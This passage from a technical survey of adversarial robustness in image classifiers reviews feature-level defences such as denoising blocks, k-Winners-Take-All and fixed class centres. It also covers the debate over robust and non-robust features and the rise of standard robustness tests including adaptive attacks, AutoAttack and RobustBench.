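Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned linear maps, $d$ is the number of channels, and $C(u)$ is the sum of the weights. If 100 positions show the same texture and each carries an independent disturbance, averaging reduces the disturbance to about a tenth. But a white-box attacker can choose disturbances that don't cancel, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

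Averaging can also remove useful detail. The block therefore passes the average through a learned $1\times1$ convolution, which mixes the channels at each position, and adds the result to the original features. Every step is differentiable, and Xie and colleagues computed their attacks' gradients through the blocks. They added four blocks to ResNet-152, a large residual network, and trained the whole network adversarially on ImageNet with 30 PGD steps per batch. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 of its 256 levels and aimed at a random wrong label.

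| Adversarially trained network | Clean images | 10 PGD steps | 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The paper's main comparison is with logit pairing, which scored 27.9%, or 27.8 percentage points lower. Even without denoising blocks, the network scored 24.6 points higher than logit pairing because of more thorough adversarial training and a different, larger architecture. The blocks added the remaining 3.2 points.

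Xie and colleagues tested whether those 3 points came merely from making the network larger. They built "null" blocks, which have the convolution but do no averaging, and these did worse than every kind of denoising they tried, including a plain local average. Adding four ordinary residual blocks also helped less than adding the denoising blocks. When they removed the $1\times1$ convolution, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell to 52.1%, slightly below that of the network with no blocks. The network failed to train without the connection that adds back the original features.

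It is less certain that the blocks work by removing the attacker's noise. With adversarial training, they raised accuracy on clean images by 3.0 points, almost as much as under attack. Assuming the network also got the clean version of an image right whenever it got the attacked version right, 2,000 steps of PGD left 63% of its correct answers intact without the blocks and 65% with them. Most of the gain may therefore come from the blocks making adversarial training work better in general. With ordinary training, they changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Xie and colleagues had no direct measurement of the noise, because adding a block changes the scale of all the features and makes noise levels hard to compare.

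The denoising blocks helped more against attackers without access to the network. In this test, an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under five different attacks, with twice the budget. The pixel denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which had won the 2017 competition, scored 0.04%. Plain adversarial training scored 43.1%. Adding four denoising blocks raised this to 46.4%, and adding one after every residual block raised it to 49.5%. A network of this last kind won the 2018 competition with 50.6%, about 10 points ahead of the runner-up.

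All the white-box figures are for attacks that aimed for a randomly chosen label, which is harder than causing any wrong label when there are 1,000 classes. The later style attack on a network with denoising blocks doesn't contradict these figures, because it wasn't limited to the pixel budget.

### Feature scattering and latent adversarial training

Logit pairing and denoising kept the usual training attack, which raises the classification loss. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) replaced that attack to avoid label leaking. An attack that uses the correct label can leave a trace of that label in the image, and the network may learn to rely on the trace instead of resisting the attack. Feature scattering generates training images without using labels. It perturbs a batch of images together to move their features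 away from those of the clean batch, taking the relations between the images into account.

In the LAFEAT comparison, the accuracy of Zhang and Wang's defence fell from a claimed 60.6% to 36.6% under AutoAttack. This is well below the 47% of plain adversarial training, although that figure comes from different attacks. The defence's choice of training images may explain its low accuracy. A large shift in feature space can be harmless. If an image's features lie at distance 1 from the boundary between two classes, a shift of 3 parallel to the boundary leaves the label unchanged, while a shift of 1.1 towards it changes the label. A network that trains on large but harmless shifts hasn't trained on the worst images within the budget.

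Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, kept ordinary adversarial training and added a further stage. They found that small changes made directly to the hidden layers of an adversarially trained network could easily fool it, even though it resisted changes to the image. Latent adversarial training fine-tunes such a network on perturbed features. In simplified form, with a limit $r$ on the change $\eta$ to the features, it adds the objective

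$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le r} L\big(h(g(x)+\eta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

A weak hidden layer matters only if a permitted pixel change can produce the harmful $\eta$ in that layer, and adversarial training may already prevent this. Kumari and colleagues also used the hidden layers to build an attack on the image itself, which is a more relevant test. The LAFEAT experiments of 2021 suggest that attacking or training the hidden layers gains little, since neither changed the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network much.

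The limit $r$ is also hard to interpret because a network can make it less severe by enlarging its features, as Goodfellow and colleagues had seen in 2014.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao and colleagues proposed a change to the activation function in 2020. In place of the ReLU, each layer keeps its $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(u)_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } u,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

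Xiao and colleagues deliberately hid their network's gradients, which most defences that hid gradients had done by accident. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so that a small change can make the output jump. Stochastic activation pruning had also favoured large activations, but it drew them at random. If $k=1$ and the activations are 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, the layer outputs $(2.00, 0, 0)$. If an attacker raises the second activation by 0.02, the output becomes $(0, 2.01, 0)$, whereas with a ReLU it would have changed by only 0.02. Over many layers, such jumps make the gradient at one point nearly useless a short distance away.

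The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original tests. The loss swung up and down without a trend, and PGD seemed to find adversarial images by luck. When they plotted the loss near clean images, they found plateaus separated by sudden jumps. Changing an image by 0.1% was enough to cross several plateaus. The gradient gives only the slope of the current plateau, so PGD could not use it to predict the loss on the next one.

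They therefore averaged the gradient over many nearby points:

$$\bar g(x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(\theta, x'+\delta_j, y), \qquad M = 20{,}000.$$

Each $\delta_j$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the full perturbation budget, so the average gradient follows the general slope of the loss surface and ignores individual plateaus. The calculation resembles Expectation over Transformation, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. It requires heavy computation, with two million gradients per image over 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

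The second figure is more striking, because ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 40% accuracy at this budget. The new activation function removed nearly all of that accuracy, since a network that makes PGD less effective as an attack also makes it less effective during training.

Xiao and colleagues had also tested adversarial images made using an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues answered that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can hardly disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack.

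### Class centres placed far apart

Pang and colleagues tried to separate the classes. Before training, their method fixes one point $\mu_c$ in feature space for each class $c$. All these centres have the same length and lie as far from one another as possible. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss then pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\,\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2.$$

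The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre in feature space. For ten classes and centres of length 1, any two centres are 1.49 apart, so features that start at their own class's centre have to move at least half that distance, about 0.75, to change class. Because the centres are fixed, the network can't lower its loss by shrinking all the features, as it can with simpler penalties on feature distance.

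Tramèr and colleagues gave their attack the same kind of objective as the defence, minimising the distance from $g(x')$ to the centre $\mu_t$ of a wrong class. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. Earlier attacks had looked ineffective because, as with k-Winners-Take-All, gradients near the image were a poor guide to what happened further away.

The centres fix distances in feature space and the attacker's budget limits distances in pixels, but the loss does not control how far the features move for a given pixel change. If the network turns a pixel change of length 0.5 into a feature change of length 1.5, the attacker can cross from one centre to another however well they are placed. Unlike a loss on clean images, adversarial training discourages such large feature changes because it uses adversarially perturbed images.

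### Robust and non-robust features

Adversarial training held up better than these additions, and a theory from 2019 offers a reason. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial images exploit patterns that really do help to classify ordinary images. They use "feature" more broadly than for the numbers in a hidden layer: a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

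$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and it is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose one feature has an average agreement of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.2. Its agreement stays positive, at 0.6, so the feature is robust. If another feature has an average agreement of 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, its agreement falls to −0.2 and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both predict the label.

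To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that contained only one kind of feature. For the robust set, they took an adversarially trained network and, for each CIFAR-10 image $x$, changed an unrelated training image until its last-layer features matched those of $x$. They gave the new image the label of $x$. Anything the robust network did not respond to stayed as it was in the starting image, so it was unrelated to the label. Sabour and colleagues had matched features in the same way, but had limited how much the pixels could change. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network in the ordinary way, without adversarial images. As a control, they built a second set using the features of an ordinary network.

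| Training images | Training | Clean images | $L_2$ budget 0.25 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to the robust network | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to the ordinary network | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust set had considerable robustness without adversarial training, even under up to 2,500 steps of PGD. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the standard training procedure. The set doesn't replace adversarial training, though, because it was made using an adversarially trained network, and at the larger budget the network trained on it had less than a third of the original's robustness.

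In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a small adversarial change to every training image so that an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the image with that wrong label. An image that still looked like a cat could now be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal ones. When they had chosen the wrong labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly. When they had shifted every class to the next one, so that all cats became "deer", it still classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If the network trained on shifted labels had learned the visible shapes, it would have called normal cats "deer" and scored close to zero. It must have learned something from the adversarial changes that also holds for normal images.

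They also worked through a simple case mathematically, with two classes that follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Adversarial training against an $L_2$ attacker makes the classifier behave as if a direction with variance $s$ had the variance

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac1\lambda + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, so it keeps 84% of its weight on the wide direction but only 7% on the narrow one, where small changes had mattered most. In this model, adversarial training already does what feature-space defences attempt: it stops the classifier from relying on features that an attacker can easily move.

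### Objections to the theory

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the adversarial changes also carried faint traces of robust features. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on these alone. Trained on the set with random wrong labels, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images, so robust features can explain some of the original result. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for a reduced version of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so robust features could explain a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. Trained on the set with shifted labels, the model reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that most of the original accuracy with shifted labels plausibly came from non-robust features.

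Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial images contain no useful features at all. His attack pushes one network $f$ towards the wrong label $t$ while keeping ten other networks $f_i$ on the correct label $y$:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD images fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with his images, the new network classified 2.5% of normal images correctly. It learned the visible shapes instead, and so gave the shifted label in 75.9% of cases.

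Nakkiran got a weaker version of the original finding even with ordinary PGD, with 23.7% for the correct label and 40.4% for the shifted one. The attack and the budget evidently affect how much a network learns from adversarial changes.

He also built a classification problem in which non-robust features should not exist. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. He flipped 10% of the labels at random and trained a network until it fitted nearly all 10,000 training images. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter the network's prediction for almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising wrong labels.

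In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing "bugs" such as overfitting would not remove those. They saw Nakkiran's images, which lacked useful features and also failed to transfer between networks, as further support for their theory that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features.

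Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned the role of the adversarial changes. He trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it also worked on the normal test set. He saw the original experiment as a special case of one network learning from another's mistakes. The original team replied that this restates their own explanation, because a network can learn from another's mistakes only if those mistakes reflect features that help to classify normal images.

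Later papers still disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose, and so are entangled with robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are really features, arguing that a truly useful feature should also let a network learn good representations from it alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both sides of the 2019 debate and distinguishes images that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights.

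### Features that share the same neurons

More recent work looks for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with 512 units can represent thousands of concepts if it assigns each one a direction in feature space and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If concept $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, the layer's output is $\sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off concept $j$ gives

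$$v_j^\top \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

for directions of length 1. The last sum is interference. It usually stays small because few concepts are active in any one image. With an overlap of 0.1, one other concept at full strength 1 adds just 0.1 to the reading. But an attacker who raises 100 such concepts by 0.05 each adds 0.5, although no single one has changed much. The arithmetic is that of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, with concepts in place of pixels.

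In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small linear networks that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions, so the classes' directions overlapped. They used the overlaps to calculate the most harmful change to an input, and PGD found nearly the same change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned separate directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the training data was strongly correlated, separately trained networks arranged their classes in the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and 5% transferred.

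Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the shift in the logits of the uninvolved classes with the shift predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so this overlap can't be the main reason for them. The researchers say superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay squeezed the features into fewer effective dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

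Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made attacks more harmful, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, a network without adversarial training had about twice as much interference as one with it.

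In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test how robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, because nobody has a method for changing superposition there directly. Sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active concepts at a time, worked better on adversarially trained networks. They read this as a sign of less superposition. But a network that has dropped its non-robust features would also have fewer concepts to store, so the result also fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues and doesn't show that less interference made the network robust.

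The Max-Mahalanobis loss is a rough test of a defence that removes overlap only at the end of the network. The cosine between any two of its ten centres is −1/9, about the same overlap as in the ten-dimensional transformers, yet its accuracy still fell below 0.5%. If interference is what attackers exploit, most of it must arise in earlier layers, where researchers don't know the concepts in advance and must find them before measuring their overlap.

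## 2019–2022: How robustness tests became standard

Nearly every defence described so far came with experiments that seemed to show that it was robust. By early 2019, enough of these experiments had turned out to have the same few flaws that Carlini and colleagues could write guidelines for testing a defence. The group included researchers known for breaking defences, such as Athalye, and others who had designed them, such as Papernot and Mądry.

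### The 2019 guidelines

Robustness is harder to measure than accuracy on ordinary images, which only requires counting correct answers. A network is robust if no permitted change to an image makes the network misclassify it, and nobody can try every change. When an attack fails, either the network is robust or the attack is weak. Many of the guidelines are checks for a weak attack, and several turn the 2018 warning signs of hidden gradients into routine experiments.

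One way to check an attack is to double its number of steps. If it then succeeds more often, it hadn't converged, and the first result overstated robustness. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. Adversarial logit pairing, which its designers tested with 20 steps, would have failed this check.

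Testers should also raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image flat grey, so no CIFAR-10 classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. With no limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so if the classifier still labels some images correctly, the attack is broken.

Verma and Swami misread this check when they tested a defence that combined several networks through an error-correcting code. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and took the falling accuracy curve as evidence that the defence didn't mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the same curve that it did, because 40% accuracy is impossible at that budget. The defence took logarithms of numbers it had just squeezed between 0 and 1, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and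 colleagues removed those operations, changed the loss and repeated the attack from several starting points. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

Black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs, shouldn't beat white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, since averages can hide a failure. An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each fool the network on 50 of 100 images, robust accuracy is 50% if they fool it on the same images, but zero if the two sets don't overlap.

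The guidelines also cover defences with several components. Designers often add one component to improve robustness and another to repair a side effect of the first. Carlini and colleagues advise removing the robustness component and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, the other component is probably interfering with the attack.

They warned that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every check, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues doesn't satisfy all of them. The most important test is an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence by someone trying hard to break it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had also tested detectors against attackers who didn't know about them, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They now regretted not having made that purpose clear and discouraged others from citing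 the study to justify such a weak test.

### Thirteen defences and their adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr's team chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and broke all of them. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of a comparable network without the defence. The designers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

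The attacks used existing techniques that the designers could have used themselves: PGD, stand-in gradients, averaging over randomness and feature matching. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that designers missed these attacks partly because earlier attack papers showed only the final successful attack. Designers then copied an "adaptive" attack made for some other defence. The 2020 paper therefore records the whole process for each defence, including failed attempts: reading the paper and its code, guessing where the defence might fail, testing the guess, and revising the attack.

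Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A detector by Hu and colleagues rejected an image if noise changed the classifier's output too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example took too many steps. Hu and colleagues had attacked it with a loss made of four terms, which are hard to optimise together. Tramèr and colleagues first made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ and then searched the straight line back to the original,

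$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x,$$

for a point that passed both checks. If a point was robust to noise but too far from the boundary, they moved towards the original, and if it was too close they moved back. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0% and the detector caught nothing.

Another recurring theme is the choice of the attack's loss. A loss is consistent if raising it brings the attack closer to success. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if its optimiser is perfect. This problem is separate from gradient masking, which makes a loss hard to raise.

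Tramèr and colleagues had expected a defence by Yin and colleagues to hold up, but found that its tests used a loss that could rise without the attack succeeding. The defence combined an ordinary classifier with one adversarially trained detector for each class. If the classifier answered "truck", the defence rejected the image unless the truck detector gave it a high enough score. Yin and colleagues' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. Suppose the fooled classifier answers "truck", the threshold is 1, the truck detector gives 0.5 and the ship detector, also for a wrong class, gives 0.8. The attack might push the ship score up to 3, which greatly raises the loss, but the classifier still answers "truck" and the truck detector still rejects the image.

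The corrected attack picks one wrong class $t$ and sticks to it. With $Z$ for the classifier's logits and $d_t$ for the score of that class's detector, it maximises

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x')<\kappa,\\ d_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad m_t(x') = Z(x')_t-\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i .$$

The attack first targets the classifier until class $t$ leads by a small margin $\kappa$, then targets the detector for that class. The attacker repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the best result. At a 5% false-positive rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point, which is part of why Tramèr and colleagues thought the remaining robustness was probably real.

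They also found that several defences, like k-Winners-Take-All, reduced the robustness gained from adversarial training. ME-Net, which hides random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 32% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, while the same architecture kept more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued that for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. This is convincing for fixed attacks, but it doesn't rule out an automated process that studies each defence and writes a new attack for it, though in 2020 only people could do this.

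### AutoAttack

Someone comparing fifty defences can't spend weeks on each. In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, pointed out that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their tests wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without new settings for every defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

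- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD-DLR, the same method with a new loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

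Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its result depends heavily on that choice. APGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted region, then reduces them to refine the result. Its initial step size is twice the perturbation budget, and it checks its progress at fixed points, which for 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

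The new loss addresses the problem that had made defensive distillation look strong, the vanishing gradient of the cross-entropy loss when logits are large. The Carlini-Wagner loss works on logits directly, but its size still changes with their scale. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the scale out:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\ne y} Z(x)_j - Z(x)_y}{a - c},$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $a$ is the largest logit and $c$ is the third-largest. If the correct class has logit 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the loss is $(6-10)/(10-2) = -0.5$. With logits of 1,000, 600 and 200 it is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss becomes positive only when the network gives a wrong label.

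Across 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. With either loss, accuracy under APGD was less than two points lower than with a well-chosen fixed step size. The largest effects came from individual defences with badly scaled logits. A defence based on neural level sets kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 41.2% with the targeted DLR loss. Yu and colleagues' later comparison lists 79.7% as this defence's claimed accuracy, but Croce and Hein give the published figure as 43.2%.

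Combining different attacks also makes a robustness test stronger, because they succeed on different images. One defence kept between 31.2% and 64.2% accuracy under four attacks applied separately, but only 29.4% when all four were combined.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, accuracy differed from the published figure by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts. For nine randomised defences, AutoAttack averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB, because FAB's adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. All nine defences had lower accuracy than published, seven of them by more than 10 points.

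Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost only 3 points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, while feature scattering lost 24. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden layers as well as images, fell from 53.0% to 49.1%, staying 5 points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network. That lead can't be attributed to perturbing hidden layers, because the two networks come from separate papers and the comparison doesn't control for architecture or other differences in training.

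### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public ranking. By 2021 the ranking contained more than 120 evaluations, and anyone could download over 80 of the networks. It uses fixed perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Designers submit their trained weights, and the organisers run the attacks.

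The ranking accepts only classifiers that AutoAttack can test fairly. It excludes three kinds:

- classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that round pixel values, because they need a hand-made stand-in gradient or a weaker attack without gradients;
- classifiers that make random choices for each image, because the randomness makes gradients noisy and the same image may get different labels;
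- classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each image, because computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these restrictions could bias the ranking, but they preferred a trustworthy comparison of some defences to an open one with many inflated figures. They said they would lift the restrictions if someone developed a reliable standard test.

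Among feature-space defences, the rules exclude stochastic activation pruning because it is random. Detectors don't fit either, because AutoAttack is designed only to cause a wrong label, not to avoid rejection. Denoising blocks, penalties on feature differences and fixed class centres qualify because the trained network is deterministic and has ordinary gradients.

k-Winners-Take-All qualifies too, and it exposed a weakness. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from a claimed 52.4% to 18.5%, but more than 10 points of that drop came from Square Attack, the only one of the four without gradients. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues then added an automatic warning for any network on which Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. They also list the lowest accuracy that any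 attack has achieved in a separate column, so that an adaptive attack can correct the standard figure.

In 2021 the best entries were still variants of PGD adversarial training, improved with extra data, early stopping or averaged weights.

### A test for the attack

Until 2022, researchers usually showed that a test was too weak by breaking the defence with a better attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) looked for an easier method in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They compared a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without disproving the theorem.

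Their method checks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that certainly exists. For each clean image $x$, the tester does the following:

1. Draw 999 random images from inside the budget, and one image $x_b$ from its edge, where every colour value has moved by the full 8/255.
2. Compute the last-layer features $g$ of all these images with the defended network, which otherwise stays as it is.
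3. Replace the final layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train it to separate the features of $x_b$ from those of the other images.
4. Run the designers' original attack on the new classifier, starting from $x$.

The new layer computes $w^\top g(\cdot)+b$, which must be negative for the clean image and all the inner images and positive for $x_b$. If no such layer exists, the tester skips the image. Otherwise $x_b$ is an adversarial example within the budget, and a competent attack should find it or another one nearby. Zimmermann and colleagues required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images.

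To make the test hard enough, the boundary was placed very close to the features of $x_b$, so that only a small region counts as adversarial. The attack was also compared with random guessing, because if guessing succeeds about as often, the test is too easy to measure how well the attack works.

If a defence uses a detector, the planted image must also pass it. An attack that ignores the detector might still succeed by luck, because many images in the test may pass anyway. A second version of the test therefore plants an image that the detector rejects and reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find an image that the detector would normally reject. A good attack has to succeed in both versions.

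The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed a test of whether their attacks could find a planted adversarial example. Earlier work had already broken nine of the eleven, consistent with the test results, and the other two failures led to new attacks that broke those defences. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had left part of the network updating itself during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the example every time, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

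The other newly broken defence was ML-LOO, a detector that uses the classifier's earlier activations. The attack first used to evaluate it ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63% in the two versions of the test. A new attack that fooled the classifier while matching the features of a normal image scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly but pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this, because the network always classifies the clean image correctly in the test's two-class problem. The other was the evaluation of feature scattering, where random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time.

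The test can also show that a successful attack could be stronger. A 2021 attack broke Shan and colleagues' trapdoor detector but missed some planted examples, so a stronger attack on that detector probably exists.

A failed test shows that the evidence for a defence is poor, but the defence may still be strong. All thirteen defences turned out to be weak, so these experiments don't measure how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust network. The test also has to be rebuilt for classifiers without a linear last layer, which is easy for those with fixed class centres but may be impossible for some generative classifiers.

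### Ranking known methods and testing new ones

AutoAttack's fixed settings make comparisons possible, because every network is tested with the same attacks and designers can't choose one that favours their own defence. But the attacks aren't adapted to each defence, so they give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and how loose that bound is depends on how the defence works.

Croce and colleagues reported a difference of only 0.03 points between the best and second-best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Many researchers had attacked that network by then, so the upper bound on its robust accuracy is probably tight. For k-Winners-Take-All, AutoAttack found 18.5% accuracy under attack, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16% with their own attack. Xie and colleagues' denoising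 blocks gained about 3 points over adversarial training. A gain of that size is significant when comparing two ordinary adversarially trained networks, but for a new feature-space mechanism the standard test could easily be wrong by more than 3 points.

Tramèr and colleagues wanted papers on new defences to focus entirely on adaptive attacks and put standard ones in an appendix. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimum test and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack. The two positions are compatible, but adaptive attacks take far more work. AutoAttack runs from a short script, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues counted only about one paper that retests defences for every ten that propose them. Most new defences therefore get a standard score long before an outsider tries to break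 them.

RobustBench and AutoAttack are still in use in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. To show how much accuracy robust networks lose, VanillaBench adds the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, which RobustBench doesn't provide. The most recent robust networks lose less than early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. A feature-space defence also needs to be compared with adversarial training alone, but a ranking of submitted networks includes that baseline only if someone submits it.

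## 2021–2026: Feature modules added to adversarial training

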